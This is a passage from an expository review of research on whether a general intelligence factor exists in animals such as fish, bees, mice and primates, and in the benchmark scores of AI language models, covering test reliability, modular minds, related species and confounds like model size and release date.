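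So the positive manifold remains in the meta-analysis but looks much weaker. Aellen, Burkart and Bshary (2022), in *No evidence for general intelligence in a fish*, report the meta-analysis's results by species. The average correlation was significantly positive in all four mammal species and in five of the seven bird species. Low correlations also occur in humans. The seven UK Biobank tests that de la Fuente and colleagues analysed had an average correlation of only 0.232.

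The 555 correlations also provide less evidence than 555 independent ones would. Woodley of Menie and colleagues found that three of the chimpanzee papers used the same 99 animals, and that two pheasant studies drew on the same flock. Poirier and colleagues' other proposal is to keep the scores separate. In a case study of related animals, they analysed the individual traits together in a mixed model, which can separate genetic from other sources of variation, and found genetic links between particular abilities that a single summary score would have hidden.

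### Sample size and scoring

Most of these studies are too small to measure correlations of this size. Völter and colleagues calculate that a study needs 84 animals for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. Galsworthy and colleagues put the number at 194 for a correlation of 0.2, which is more animals than in any study described so far. With 11 animals, about a third of the correlations between unrelated tasks will be above 0.3 or below −0.3 by chance, and the first component will reflect whichever of these are consistent with one another. For the 11 spotted bowerbirds, Woodley of Menie and colleagues give a confidence interval equivalent to a share between 1 and 82 per cent.

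Scoring by speed creates a different problem. Van Horik and colleagues timed how long a pheasant took to catch the moving worm, and Banerjee and colleagues timed how long a tamarin took to grab a swinging raisin. An animal can be quick because it has worked out what to do, but also because it is hungry or agile. If most tasks in a battery are timed, hunger and agility will make the scores correlate.

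Scoring both time and errors on a task can also count the same performance twice. Galsworthy and colleagues reanalysed 1920 data on 71 mice, using both measures for each of four tasks. A mouse that takes wrong turns also takes longer, so the two measures are bound to correlate. The first factor explained 61 per cent of the variance. Correlations between measures from different arenas averaged 0.40, and if all eight measures had correlated at that level, it would have explained only 48 per cent. Galsworthy and colleagues avoided this double counting in their own studies by taking a single score from each arena.

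### Motivation and boldness

A mouse that is strongly motivated to escape the water will do well throughout a battery of swimming tasks, whatever its abilities. Galsworthy and colleagues compared six earlier samples of mice to see how much motivation matters. In three of them, every task relied on the same motive, and correlations between performance in different arenas averaged 0.36 to 0.40. In the three with varied motives, including the one from Matzel's laboratory, they averaged 0.12 to 0.22. Motivation may not explain the whole difference, since a battery with one motive may also contain more similar tasks, and one of the single-motive studies used only spatial problems.

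Motivation can also make an animal's scores differ between tasks. Van Horik and colleagues put a worm inside a transparent tube and counted how often each pheasant pecked at the wall before going round to the open end. A hungry bird would probably peck more and so score worse for self-control, but hunger helped it catch the moving worm.

Boldness affects which animals provide data. Of the 200 pheasant chicks that van Horik and colleagues hatched, 31 took part in every trial of every task. Aellen and colleagues warn that experiments on wild birds mostly attract bold or motivated individuals. Such a sample may not represent its species, and its correlations could be higher or lower than those in the whole population.

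Researchers can't always tell whether to treat boldness as a nuisance variable. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* reports a common factor in a test battery for dogs and examines its relation to exploration and liking for novelty. Exploratory dogs might be more willing to engage with the tasks. They may also have found more problems to solve during their lives and become better at solving them. Removing the effect of exploration would correct an error if these dogs were only more willing, but it would discard real ability if they had become better at solving problems. The paper therefore treats its factor as a statistical construct that needs validation before anyone calls it general intelligence.

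### Low repeatability

A test can't reveal stable differences between animals if their ranking changes every time they take it. Researchers measure how consistent the differences are with repeatability (R), the proportion of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between individuals. R is 1 if each animal always gets the same score but scores differ between animals, and 0 if the animals differ no more than chance would produce.

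*The repeatability of cognitive performance* (Cauchoix, Chow and colleagues, 2018) combined 44 studies of 25 species. When animals repeated the same task, average repeatability was between 0.15 and 0.28, depending on whether the analysis adjusted for factors such as test order, sex and age. When they took different tasks meant to measure the same ability, it was between 0.20 and 0.27. Repeatability is higher for measures of animal personality, at about 0.37.

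In a study of pheasants by van Horik and colleagues, each bird had 50 trials to learn that food was in a green well and not a blue one, then 50 more with the colours reversed. Each bird later repeated the procedure with yellow and pink. The researchers found relatively little consistency in how individual birds performed on similar tasks. In a later paper from the same group, *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, most correlations between similar tasks were again weak, and only three out of six were significant. If performance on one pair of colours predicts performance on another so weakly, strong correlations between colour learning and memory for places would be surprising.

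Self-control tasks have the same weakness. Völter and colleagues analyzed data from 192 animals of 15 species that had done both the tube task and a task in which food was moved to a new hiding place. Animals that passed one were no more likely to do well on the other. But each animal had only one trial with the hidden food, so luck probably decided many of the results. The finding doesn't establish whether self-control is one ability or several.

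### Why weak and strong factors can both mislead

Woodley of Menie and colleagues object that Poirier's average is low mainly because the tests are unreliable. A standard formula describes the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(Rₓ × Rᵧ)

where Rₓ and Rᵧ are the reliabilities of the two tests. If both equal 0.28, the top of the range from Cauchoix and colleagues, even perfectly correlated abilities would produce an observed correlation of only 0.28. An observed 0.185 would then correspond to a true correlation of 0.66. If both reliabilities were 0.15, the maximum would be 0.15, which is lower than the average Poirier and colleagues actually found.

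That last result can't be literally right. The two meta-analyses cover different animals and tasks, so their averages don't combine exactly. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated, but an animal that is ill or frightened during a week of testing may do badly on everything. Still, the objection is serious, because tests this unreliable could hide a strong connection between abilities.

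Unreliability also lowers the share of variance that a general factor explains, because that share is calculated from the same correlations. Comparing these shares, as Woodley of Menie and colleagues propose, therefore doesn't solve the problem. Averaging several tests of the same ability would help, because chance errors partly cancel, but few batteries include enough tests to do this.

Correcting for unreliability also fails to remove shared influences that have nothing to do with ability. Suppose an animal's ability at a task accounts for a share a of the variance in its score, and its motivation, which is the same on every task, accounts for a share m. The rest is chance. If abilities at different tasks have a true correlation of ρ, and motivation is unrelated to ability, the scores correlate at

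r = aρ + m

Two invented batteries with five tasks each show what can happen:

| | Battery A | Battery B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance due to ability (a) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance due to motivation (m) | 0 | 0.35 |
| True correlation between abilities (ρ) | 0.60 | 0 |
| Observed correlation | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| First-component share | 32% | 48% |
| Repeatability (a + m) | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Correlation after correction | 0.60 | 0.58 |

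The general factor looks weak in battery A, where abilities are closely connected, and strong in battery B, where they are unconnected. Correcting the observed correlation by dividing it by the repeatability makes the two batteries look almost the same. The correction can't distinguish motivation from ability because both are equally repeatable in this example. Cauchoix and colleagues similarly note that their own results could partly reflect lasting differences in motivation, personality or physical skill.

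Better experiments can separate these influences. Völter and colleagues recommend first checking that a task provokes the mistake the ability should prevent. In the hidden-food task, for example, an experimenter can add a third cup that never contains food. An animal that returns to the old hiding place has probably failed to suppress a habit, whereas one that picks the third cup may just be distracted. Researchers should then retest the animals and keep only tasks that rank them consistently. Finally, they should measure several abilities, using several tasks for each. If two self-control tasks correlate more strongly with each other than with memory tasks, that is evidence of a distinct ability and not only of a general willingness to take part.

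### Fish, bees and wild mice

Aellen and colleagues tested 69 wild-caught cleaner fish, which eat parasites off other fish, on reversing a learned choice, swimming around a barrier, and choosing between different numbers of squares. The correlations between pairs of tasks were 0.03, −0.05 and −0.14, none of them significantly different from zero. The first principal component explained 38.5 per cent of the variance, barely above the 33 per cent expected for three unrelated tasks, and the number task loaded on it in the opposite direction from the other two.

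Woodley of Menie and colleagues reanalysed these data and reported a general factor with positive loadings on all three tasks. They averaged each fish's ranks and correlated each task with that average. Because each task is part of the average, some positive correlation is inevitable. Three unrelated tasks would each correlate with the average at 0.58, which squares to 33 per cent of the variance. They found 29.9 per cent. With a fourth task they found 19.3 per cent, when unrelated tasks would give 25. Both results are lower than unrelated tasks would give, so the reanalysis supports Aellen and colleagues. Woodley of Menie and colleagues advise caution because their factor captures less variance than a single task.

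Three tasks are very few, and Aellen and colleagues call the results of their fish study preliminary. They also found, and couldn't explain, that swimming around a barrier correlated at −0.28 with another test of self-control, in which a fish had to eat a less preferred food to keep the meal going. In Trinidadian guppies, Prentice and colleagues (2022) found a factor that explained 57 per cent of the variation among 80 fish on three learning tasks.

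Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2024) make the boldest claim, reporting a general factor in bees in *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)*. They reanalysed two experiments in which bees learned that one colour or odour meant sugar, then learned the reverse. The bees then learned that two signals that each meant sugar when presented alone meant no sugar when presented together. The general factor explained 46.8 per cent of the variance for colours and 52.3 per cent for odours, similar to the shares found in human test batteries.

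The samples contained only about 29 and 21 bees, and the loadings suggest a simpler explanation. The first task, simple association, loaded on the factor at 0.94 for colours and 0.997 for odours, so the factor is almost identical to the bees' score on that task. The other two tasks also require bees to associate signals with sugar. Van Horik and colleagues had warned that a battery built on one process, such as associative learning, can make a specific ability look general. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues stress that others need to replicate the result.

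In *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) chose pigeons, which researchers often test on tasks similar to those they give people and other primates. This makes it easier to build batteries that cover the same abilities in each species.

In *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023) tested 143 wild mice in a South African semi-desert on attention, problem-solving, learning, reversal learning and self-control, and recorded which survived the dry season. Mice that did better at problem-solving and self-control were more likely to survive, and surviving males were also better at reversal learning. A composite measure of general intelligence did not account for survival. This would be expected if only some abilities help a mouse survive the dry season, because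 averaging them with the others dilutes their effect. Health could also explain part of the link between performance and survival, since a healthy mouse may both solve problems better and live longer.

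## Species comparisons and the case for specialized modules

If only some abilities help an animal survive, natural selection could improve those without improving the rest. Over many generations, each species would acquire its own set of strengths. This is the modular view of the mind, and researchers can test it by comparing species as well as individuals.

### What counts as a module

The philosopher Jerry Fodor set out the classic account of mental modules in 1983. A module takes in one kind of information, works on it quickly and automatically, and develops reliably without explicit learning. It is also encapsulated, meaning that the rest of the mind can't influence how it works. Optical illusions are the standard example, since two lines can still look unequal after we have measured them and found them equal.

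Fodor mainly had perception in mind, but the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides extended the idea of modules to reasoning. They hold that when an important problem recurs over many generations, natural selection favours a mechanism dedicated to it. One of their arguments is that a wholly general mind would face too many options. With ten possible actions at each of six steps, there are a million sequences, too many for an animal to work through while a hawk approaches.

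Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) review this debate in *The evolution of general intelligence*. They agree that evolution must narrow the options, but think it can do so without building a complete module. For example, animals learn to fear snakes more easily than flowers, but they still have to learn that fear. Young animals also narrow their options by following their mothers and copying adults.

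Burkart and colleagues treat a purely modular mind as the default hypothesis. They follow the comparative psychologist Sara Shettleworth in thinking that the earliest vertebrates may have had only specialized mechanisms. Such a mind seems easy to evolve, because selection can change one part without disturbing the others. But researchers have rarely matched a specialized behaviour to its own neural tissue, even in invertebrates. In their commentary, Lewis, Al-Shawaf and Anderson answer that a module must have a specialized function but need not occupy a separate location in the brain.

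### Food-storing birds

Some birds hide food in many places and have to find it again later. Selection should give them a strong memory for places, but it has no reason to improve their memory for colours. Four invented species show what this predicts:

| Species | Stores food | Memory for places | Memory for colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 90 | 50 |
| B | Yes | 80 | 60 |
| C | No | 50 | 60 |
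| D | No | 40 | 50 |

The storing species, A and B, average 85 on places and the others average 45, while both pairs average 55 on colours. Across the four species, the correlation between the two kinds of memory is zero. If storing food had improved memory in general, A and B would score higher on both places and colours, and the correlation would be positive.

The modular view also implies that, within species A, a bird that is unusually good with places should be no better than average with colours, unless something like health affects both. If every healthy adult has the same module in working order, the birds' scores will hardly differ, so there may be nothing to correlate.

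Burkart and colleagues report that the spatial memory of food-storing birds typically doesn't extend to problems it didn't evolve to solve. But in their reply to the commentaries, they note that surprisingly few studies have tested whether the birds' memory carries over to other contexts. Across animals generally, some abilities carry over, some carry over partly, and some don't carry over at all.

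### A general dimension across primates

In 2006 Robert Deaner and colleagues pooled published experiments on 24 primate genera. The experiments covered nine kinds of problem, including reaching around a barrier, using tools, sorting objects, and reversing a learned choice. Genera that did well on one kind tended to do well on the others, and the great apes outperformed the rest. A follow-up study found that a genus's overall performance correlated strongly with its brain size.

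People often quote a figure of 85 per cent for the 2006 result, but accounts differ on what it measures. *A Modular Mind?* reports it as the share of variance that one factor explained. Burkart and colleagues describe it that way in one place, but in another as the share of species rankings that the factor predicted correctly. The second is a much weaker result, because guessing which of two species ranks higher would be right half the time.

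In 2011, Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland compared 62 primate species using published reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception, and extracting hidden food such as nuts from shells. One factor explained 65 per cent of the variance. If the five measures were all equally correlated, that would correspond to an average correlation of 0.56, about three times the 0.185 that Poirier and colleagues found among individual animals.

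Abilities aren't necessarily three times as closely connected across species, because species averages contain less chance error than individual scores and the sample was varied, running from lemurs and their relatives to apes. Burkart and colleagues point out that the first factor accounts for a larger share of the variance when the sample is more varied.

Counting reports also has problems. In their commentary, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues note that researchers had corrected for the amount of research on each species, but not for the number of animals observed. Suppose one species lives in groups of fifty and another in groups of ten, and individuals of both behave identically. An hour spent watching the larger group will yield five times as many instances of every behaviour, so all the measures will correlate.

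Burkart and colleagues reply that counts containing only noise would not correlate with brain size. But group size isn't noise, and among primates brain size is related to social complexity. A better defence is that Reader's factor also correlated with Deaner's, which came from experiments on captive animals, where the size of wild groups should matter less.

Experiments don't fully settle the matter either. The psychologist Euan Macphail argued in the 1980s that species may differ on tests because of their senses, movements or motivation rather than their intelligence. Burkart and colleagues think reversal learning largely avoids this problem, because each animal must master the original choice before the experimenter reverses it. Reversal learning was also the task most closely associated with Deaner's factor. In his commentary, Charles Locurto replies that a proper check would repeat the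 comparison using sights, smells and touch, and he doubts anyone will do the work.

### Differences tied to particular domains

Amici and colleagues, in *A Modular Mind?*, compared species using the scores of individual animals. They had results from 99 apes and monkeys of seven species on 17 tasks, which they sorted into four domains. These were inhibition, memory, keeping track of food as cups changed places, and choosing which cloth or string would pull food within reach. Their preferred statistical model divides performance into three parts:

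performance = species' overall level + species' further strength or weakness in the domain + error

If one general dimension explained all the differences between species, the interaction between species and task would be zero. It explained 17 per cent of the variance, the same share as the species' overall level. The remaining 66 per cent was error, partly because each animal had only one to three trials on many tasks. Lasting differences between individuals of the same species explained less than 4 per cent.

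Spider monkeys beat all six other species at choosing the right cloth or string, and orangutans beat all the others at inhibition. The great apes didn't outperform the monkeys overall. Because spider monkeys and orangutans each beat the other at one task, a single dimension can't explain all the differences between species. Burkart and colleagues list the study as failing to support a general factor across species, but Amici and colleagues treat a species' overall performance as a possible general factor and conclude that species differ both overall and in specific skills.

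The equal split is only a rough estimate. Four of the six experimenters worked on a single domain, so some of the apparent strengths could reflect who did the testing. When Amici and colleagues reanalysed only the three monkey species, which one person had tested, the domain-specific share was still 13 per cent. Also, most of the seven species would rank high in Deaner's comparison, and such a narrow range of overall ability leaves more room for particular strengths to show.

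Vanessa Schmitt and colleagues also used the same methods for every animal when they compared long-tailed macaques with olive baboons in 2012. According to *A Modular Mind?*, the species differed within particular domains rather than by a constant amount across all domains. Comparing two species can show that each does better in a different domain, but it can't show how strong a general dimension is, because a correlation calculated from two points is always 1, −1 or undefined.

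### Factors across species and within them

Burkart and colleagues write g for a factor among individuals of one species and G for a factor across species. Neither implies the other. If a study tests equal numbers of animals from each species, the covariance between two tests (the numerator of their correlation) splits into two parts:

overall covariance = covariance of the species averages + average covariance within species

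The two parts can differ in size and even in sign. Pooling the animals in one analysis mixes the two parts, so the result may describe neither the differences between species nor those between individuals.

A factor can appear across species that have nothing but modules. Imagine three tests, each needing a different module, and four species in which either every animal passes a test (1) or every animal fails it (0):

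| Species | Finding hidden food | Using a tool | Deceiving a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| H | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The three correlations are 0.58, 0.58 and 0.33, and the first component explains 67 per cent of the variance. That is close to what Reader and colleagues found in real primates. But no animal here has a general ability, and animals of the same species don't vary, so a factor can't be calculated within any species.

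Evolution would produce this pattern if some lineages kept their old modules and added new ones. Burkart and colleagues call this possibility cumulative modularity and think it unlikely. They argue that specialized skills need little brain tissue, so a collection of them shouldn't produce a strong correlation with brain size. Their argument makes the modular explanation less plausible but doesn't rule it out, since many small modules could still add up to a larger brain.

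Conversely, there could be a general factor within each species (g) but none across species (G). In each of ten species, for example, healthier individuals might do better on every ability, while the species excel at different things.

### Why related species are not independent

Closely related species are often alike because they inherited the same traits. Suppose two lemur species score 1 and 2 on tool use and 2 and 1 on memory, while two ape species score 9 and 10 on tool use and 10 and 9 on memory. Across the four species, the two abilities correlate at 0.97. But within each pair of relatives, the species that is better with tools has the worse memory. The high correlation comes entirely from the one ancient split between lemurs and apes.

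A larger sample doesn't help if it only adds relatives. An ordinary significance test on fifty lemurs and fifty apes would treat them as a hundred independent observations, though the difference between the two groups may have evolved only once.

The biologist Joseph Felsenstein published a solution in 1985. The analyst takes the difference between each species and its nearest relative on both traits and scales it by how long the two have been evolving apart. She then estimates the trait values of their common ancestor and repeats the procedure further back in the family tree. The four species in the example yield three such differences. In two of them, the species with more of one ability has less of the other. The ancient split therefore counts only once, as the third difference, in which one lineage has more of both.

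Another method keeps the species' own scores but adjusts for the similarity expected from shared ancestry. Burkart and colleagues used it to compare Deaner's general factor with a later measure of self-control. Across presumably 11 groups of primates, the two shared about 66 per cent of their variance, so common ancestry alone probably doesn't explain the overlap. The overlap is less impressive than it sounds, because one self-control task required reaching around a transparent barrier, and Deaner's battery also included barrier problems.

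AI models can be related, as species can. Ten models that share a base model or much of their training data provide less evidence about which abilities go together than ten models developed separately.

### Primary and secondary modules

Burkart and colleagues conclude that animals probably have both specialized mechanisms and some general intelligence. They add that a skill can look like a Fodorian module without having evolved as one. A primary module is an evolved mechanism with largely fixed content, such as a young cat's tendency to pounce on small moving objects. A secondary module is a skill that an animal learns, often with effort, and practises until it becomes automatic. One human example is applying the rules for solving an equation.

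Inherited and learned modules are both fast and effortless in an adult, so researchers have to look at how the skill develops. Chimpanzees from communities that use sticks as tools automatically see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other communities don't, which suggests that the skill is learned. Stronger evidence comes from having one species raise the young of another. If the young acquire the foster species' behaviour, an inherited module with fixed content can't be responsible.

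Secondary modules complicate the search for a general factor. Two animals with equal general ability may practise different skills, and each will then do better on the skills it has practised. Burkart and colleagues warn that a test battery could miss general intelligence for this reason. Researchers could use the same argument to explain away almost any failure to find a general factor, so it needs an independent check. Burkart and colleagues recommend testing animals that grew up in similar conditions, on basic problems such as mental rotation instead of skills such as tool use.

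Some learning fits neither category neatly. Jacobs and Gärdenfors give the example of newly hatched ducklings, which quickly learn to follow a particular object, normally their mother. The whole species shares this tendency, but experience determines which object they follow. Ducklings can even learn in this way whether two things are the same or different. An ability can also serve several domains without serving all of them. Martins and Di Paolo argue that a bundle of nerve fibres that is exceptionally well developed in humans improved our handling of sequences in language, music and complex actions, but not our spatial or social abilities.

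### Positive correlations in a modular mind

In *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, Arden and Zietsch predict that most animal species will have a g factor whether or not they have general intelligence. Random changes to a complicated system usually damage it, so a mutation that affects several abilities will tend to harm them all. Animals carrying more such mutations will score lower on many tests, which would produce correlations between abilities even if each ability were a separate module.

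Arden and Zietsch cite evidence that people score lower on cognitive tests when more of their genome consists of stretches inherited in identical copies from both parents, which exposes harmful recessive variants. They also argue that mutations carried by some individuals can't explain a factor across species, which would need another cause, such as differences in brain size or in the insulation of nerve fibres. The factor within a species (g) and the factor across species (G) might therefore be unrelated.

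Franck Ramus extends the argument to every level from genes to test scores. A gene usually influences several properties of the brain, each property influences several abilities, and each ability influences several test scores. Positive correlations follow at each step, much as they do in Thomson's model. He concludes that only the underlying parts need an evolutionary explanation, not general intelligence itself.

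A species' way of life can also make separate modules correlate. Shuker and colleagues point out that leaf-eating primates generally live in smaller groups, range less widely, and use tools less than primates with a more varied diet. A species that lives in larger groups, ranges widely and eats a varied diet may need good social skills, spatial memory and tool use, and it could evolve a separate module for each. The three abilities would then correlate across species, although none of them helped with the others.

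Bar-Hen-Schweiger, Schweiger and Henik take a different approach in *G but not g*. Despite its title, their commentary mostly discusses what the tests might have in common. They suggest that in humans, handling objects developed into manipulating them mentally, which means imagining a change and its result without carrying it out. A child does this when she considers how a scene looks to someone else. On their account, skills that evolved for one purpose gradually become available for others, and observers call this wider range of uses general intelligence.

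If the proposal is right, generality is a matter of degree and history. It could be tested by checking whether animals that handle objects in more complex ways are better at problems that require imagining changes. Burkart and colleagues call the idea intriguing and note that complex object handling correlates with brain size, but they add that nobody has yet shown that mental manipulation grew out of physical handling.

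### The reply by Burkart and colleagues

In their reply, Burkart and colleagues accept that a first component is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. They also doubt that g is a single psychological or biological trait. But they maintain that selection can act on a property that emerges from many processes, because survival depends on how well those processes work together.

They propose a way to test whether the correlations between abilities come from general intelligence or from health or other physical causes. If health produces the correlations, all abilities should correlate, including those that come from primary modules. If general intelligence produces them, abilities that come from primary modules should correlate more weakly with one another. They expect these weaker correlations partly because nearly every animal would score very high or very low on such abilities.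 But scores that barely vary would weaken the correlations under either explanation, so the test will work only with tasks difficult enough to separate the animals.

They are also too quick to accept a commentary by Woodley of Menie and colleagues, which they say explains why studies of individuals from several species rarely find a common factor. The commentary compares children with chimpanzees and reports that the children's lead was larger on tasks with higher g loadings. The relationship was almost perfect only when the analysis was limited to the three tasks on which children varied most, and three points can easily fall close to a line by chance.

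Their most useful suggestion is to teach an animal a solution in one domain and test whether the animal can apply it in another. If g reflects flexible intelligence, individuals that transfer solutions well should also have high g scores. They report that nobody had yet applied this test to g in rodents or primates.

### Which abilities belong together

Species comparisons often begin with human ideas about which abilities matter. Robert Sternberg recalls that Yup'ik children in rural Alaska did poorly on standard tests and their teachers thought them unintelligent, yet the children could find their way between villages across frozen tundra without obvious landmarks, which the teachers couldn't do. Sternberg would likewise judge animals by the skills they need in daily life. Burkart and colleagues object that if researchers test a food-storing bird only on finding stored food, they will never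 know whether its memory is specialized. Both points are sound, so test batteries should include both familiar and unfamiliar problems.

A species that does well on one kind of problem may not do as well on others. Burkart and colleagues report that hyenas match the larger monkeys and apes on social problems, but there is no evidence that they have similar ability on other kinds. Marmosets and tamarins do better than capuchins and squirrel monkeys on social problems but worse on physical ones.

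Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020), in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, argue that such cases are a reason to stop treating cognition as one thing that species have more or less of. Following a pointing finger, using tools, cooperating and taking another's perspective may go together in people, but each can evolve in response to different pressures. They don't deny that some abilities overlap, but they object to assuming the human pattern before finding out which abilities go together in the species being studied.

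## The general factor in AI benchmark scores

Researchers can study which AI abilities correlate by treating each model as a subject and each benchmark as a test. Most who have done this report strong positive correlations among benchmark scores (a "positive manifold"), often stronger than those in human test batteries. They disagree about how many factors underlie the scores, and the apparent strength of the general factor depends heavily on which models they compare.

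### The first analyses

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, which implies a first-component share of 58 per cent under the equal-correlation formula. They chose three factors using the Hull method, which weighs a solution's fit against its simplicity. The factors were comprehension (such as answering questions about a passage), language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning (which included mathematics). Together they explained 82 per cent of the variance.

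Burnell and colleagues concluded that language models' capabilities aren't monolithic. But the three factors they found correlated with one another, at 0.43, 0.51 and 0.22. A general factor above them would reproduce those correlations if comprehension loaded on it at 1.00, reasoning at 0.51 and language modelling at 0.43, so finding three factors doesn't rule out a general one. The sample was also too small to settle the matter, with only 29 models, 21 of which were versions of systems from three developers. RMSEA, a common measure of misfit, was 0.26, and researchers usually want 0.10 or less.

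Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models shared on Hugging Face and removed those that looked redundant, partly by comparing names, until 591 remained. The correlations between their 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with their figure of 0.45 to 0.50 for human test batteries. A general factor explained 65.6 per cent of the variance.

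Part of that gap comes from the tests. The typical AI test had a reliability of 0.97, while Ilić and Gignac suggest that human subtests achieve perhaps 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Correcting for unreliability raises the average correlation to about 0.61 for humans but only 0.75 for the models, which closes nearly half the gap. The AI tests were also unusually alike. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and three of those nine correlated with one another at 0.98 or more. None of the 12 tested spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac reply that even the verbal subtests of a standard human battery correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

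They called their factor "artificial general ability" because they couldn't tell whether it reflected intelligence or achievement. A model might do well on many exams because it can solve unfamiliar problems, or because its training covered the material. Correlations can't distinguish between these explanations, since a model trained on more material would do better on all the exams in either case.

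### Newer models and broader batteries

The strong factor also appears in more recent models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75 per cent of the variance. Every benchmark loaded on it at more than 0.76.

The same paper contains an example of unevenness. The researchers gave ten models a version of Raven's matrices, a reasoning test of finding the missing piece of a pattern. People get about 81 per cent right when the patterns are pictures, but a small group got only 43 per cent right when the researchers replaced the pictures with strings of characters. Models tended to do better with the text. A strong general factor across models thus coexists with a profile that is the reverse of the human one.

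*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies a wider battery of 44 benchmarks to 60 models and describes each model by its scores on several factors instead of a single average. The researchers name each factor by looking at the tasks that load on it most strongly, which takes judgement. For example, in Burnell and colleagues' data, a test designed to detect social bias had one of the highest loadings on the "reasoning" factor. They suggest that models must reason to avoid the biased answer, which is plausible, but the loading doesn't establish it.

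*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, includes tests of agentic work, in which a model operates a computer or completes a long series of steps. The first component in its analysis captures about half the variance in scores and gives every benchmark a positive weight. The second gives high positive weights to agentic tasks and negative weights to tests of video understanding, visual prediction and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on the second component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

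Claude models did worse at mathematics than their overall level would predict, though they weren't necessarily bad at it in absolute terms. The second component was only borderline significant under parallel analysis, and Epoch AI filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, which can make the data look more orderly than they are. Still, the tilt towards agentic work matches what Epoch AI describes as the public's general sense of Anthropic's priorities.

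Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared several possible structures directly. They used individual answers from more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face. For each structure they measured how badly it reproduced the correlations between questions and how far off it was when predicting answers left out of the analysis:

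| Structure | Misfit (RMSEA) | Average prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| One general factor only | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| A general factor above six abilities | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Six correlated abilities | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| A general factor plus six separate ones (bifactor) | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| The same, with the six allowed to correlate | 0.04 | 0.32 |

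Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor model, which predicts best and fits nearly as well as any. The most flexible model fits slightly better but predicts much worse, which suggests it overfits. However, a model with six unrelated abilities predicts almost as well as the bifactor model, probably because an AI system's other answers on the same benchmark indicate how it will do. The case for a general factor in these data therefore rests much more on the correlations between benchmarks than on prediction.

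The six separate factors are also less distinct than their names suggest. When the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures still fitted well. Whatever the questions share beyond the general factor does not correspond to the benchmarks they come from.

### What makes the factor look stronger

A school that gave reading and long-jump tests to six-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds together would find a strong correlation, because the older children do better at both. Among children of the same age, the correlation might disappear. Samples of AI models similarly mix small models with large ones and old with new.

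If two tests are related only through a third variable, such as release date, their correlation is the product of their separate correlations with that variable:

r(x, y) = r(x, date) × r(y, date)

In Krakauer's sample of language models, release date accounted for 47 per cent of the variance on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, and 72 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The square roots of these figures give correlations with date of 0.69 and 0.85. Date alone would therefore produce a correlation of 0.58 (their product) between the two tests, even if arithmetic and science scores were unrelated among models released on the same day. That is higher than the correlations in most human test batteries.

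Larger models also tend to score higher on the general factor. Researchers usually measure size by the number of parameters, the values a model learns during training. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, general factor scores correlated with size at 0.54, and most of the gains came below 10 billion parameters. Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor rose reliably with size. Of their six benchmark-specific factors, only the one for MMLU-Pro, which relies heavily on knowledge, rose substantially.

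Whether size and date distort the factor depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Larger models may be better at almost everything, and someone choosing among models of all sizes can use that. But an evaluator who wants to know whether mathematics and vision draw on the same ability should compare models of similar size and age. Otherwise the correlation between mathematics and vision scores mostly shows that developers have improved both.

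Training data could also explain why benchmark scores correlate. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, but some developers use more of it or select it better. These differences are necessary for the explanation, because data that was identical for every model couldn't make their scores correlate. A model trained on more of the web will know more law and more chemistry, even though neither subject helps with the other.

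Developers also know which benchmarks others will use to judge their models. If the best-funded companies collect practice material for the same ten tests, their models will improve on all ten. The scores will correlate even if practice on one test doesn't improve performance on the others. Krakauer points out that psychological testing has no equivalent of this feedback.

Finally, many entries on public leaderboards are near-copies. Anyone can fine-tune a published model by training it further on new examples, merge several models by combining their parameters, or compress one to run on cheaper hardware. Treating these entries as independent greatly overstates the evidence, as it does with related species. Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication. With 1,000 independent models, the correlation between two unrelated tests will fall outside ±0.06 only about one time in twenty. If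 the models are close copies of ten originals, the corresponding range is about ±0.63.

Copies don't necessarily raise the average correlation, though. Ilić and Gignac got very similar results as they cut their sample from 2,415 models to 1,599 and then 591, so the most obvious duplicates weren't responsible for their average correlation of 0.73. But the final cut identified duplicates by similar names and equal sizes, so it would have missed models built on the same original under unrelated names.

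### Adding size to the factor model

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that the general factor in AI scores is largely a proxy for model size. Kearns analyses 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score predicted by model size. The equal-correlation formula converts these to first-component shares of 66 and 51 per cent.

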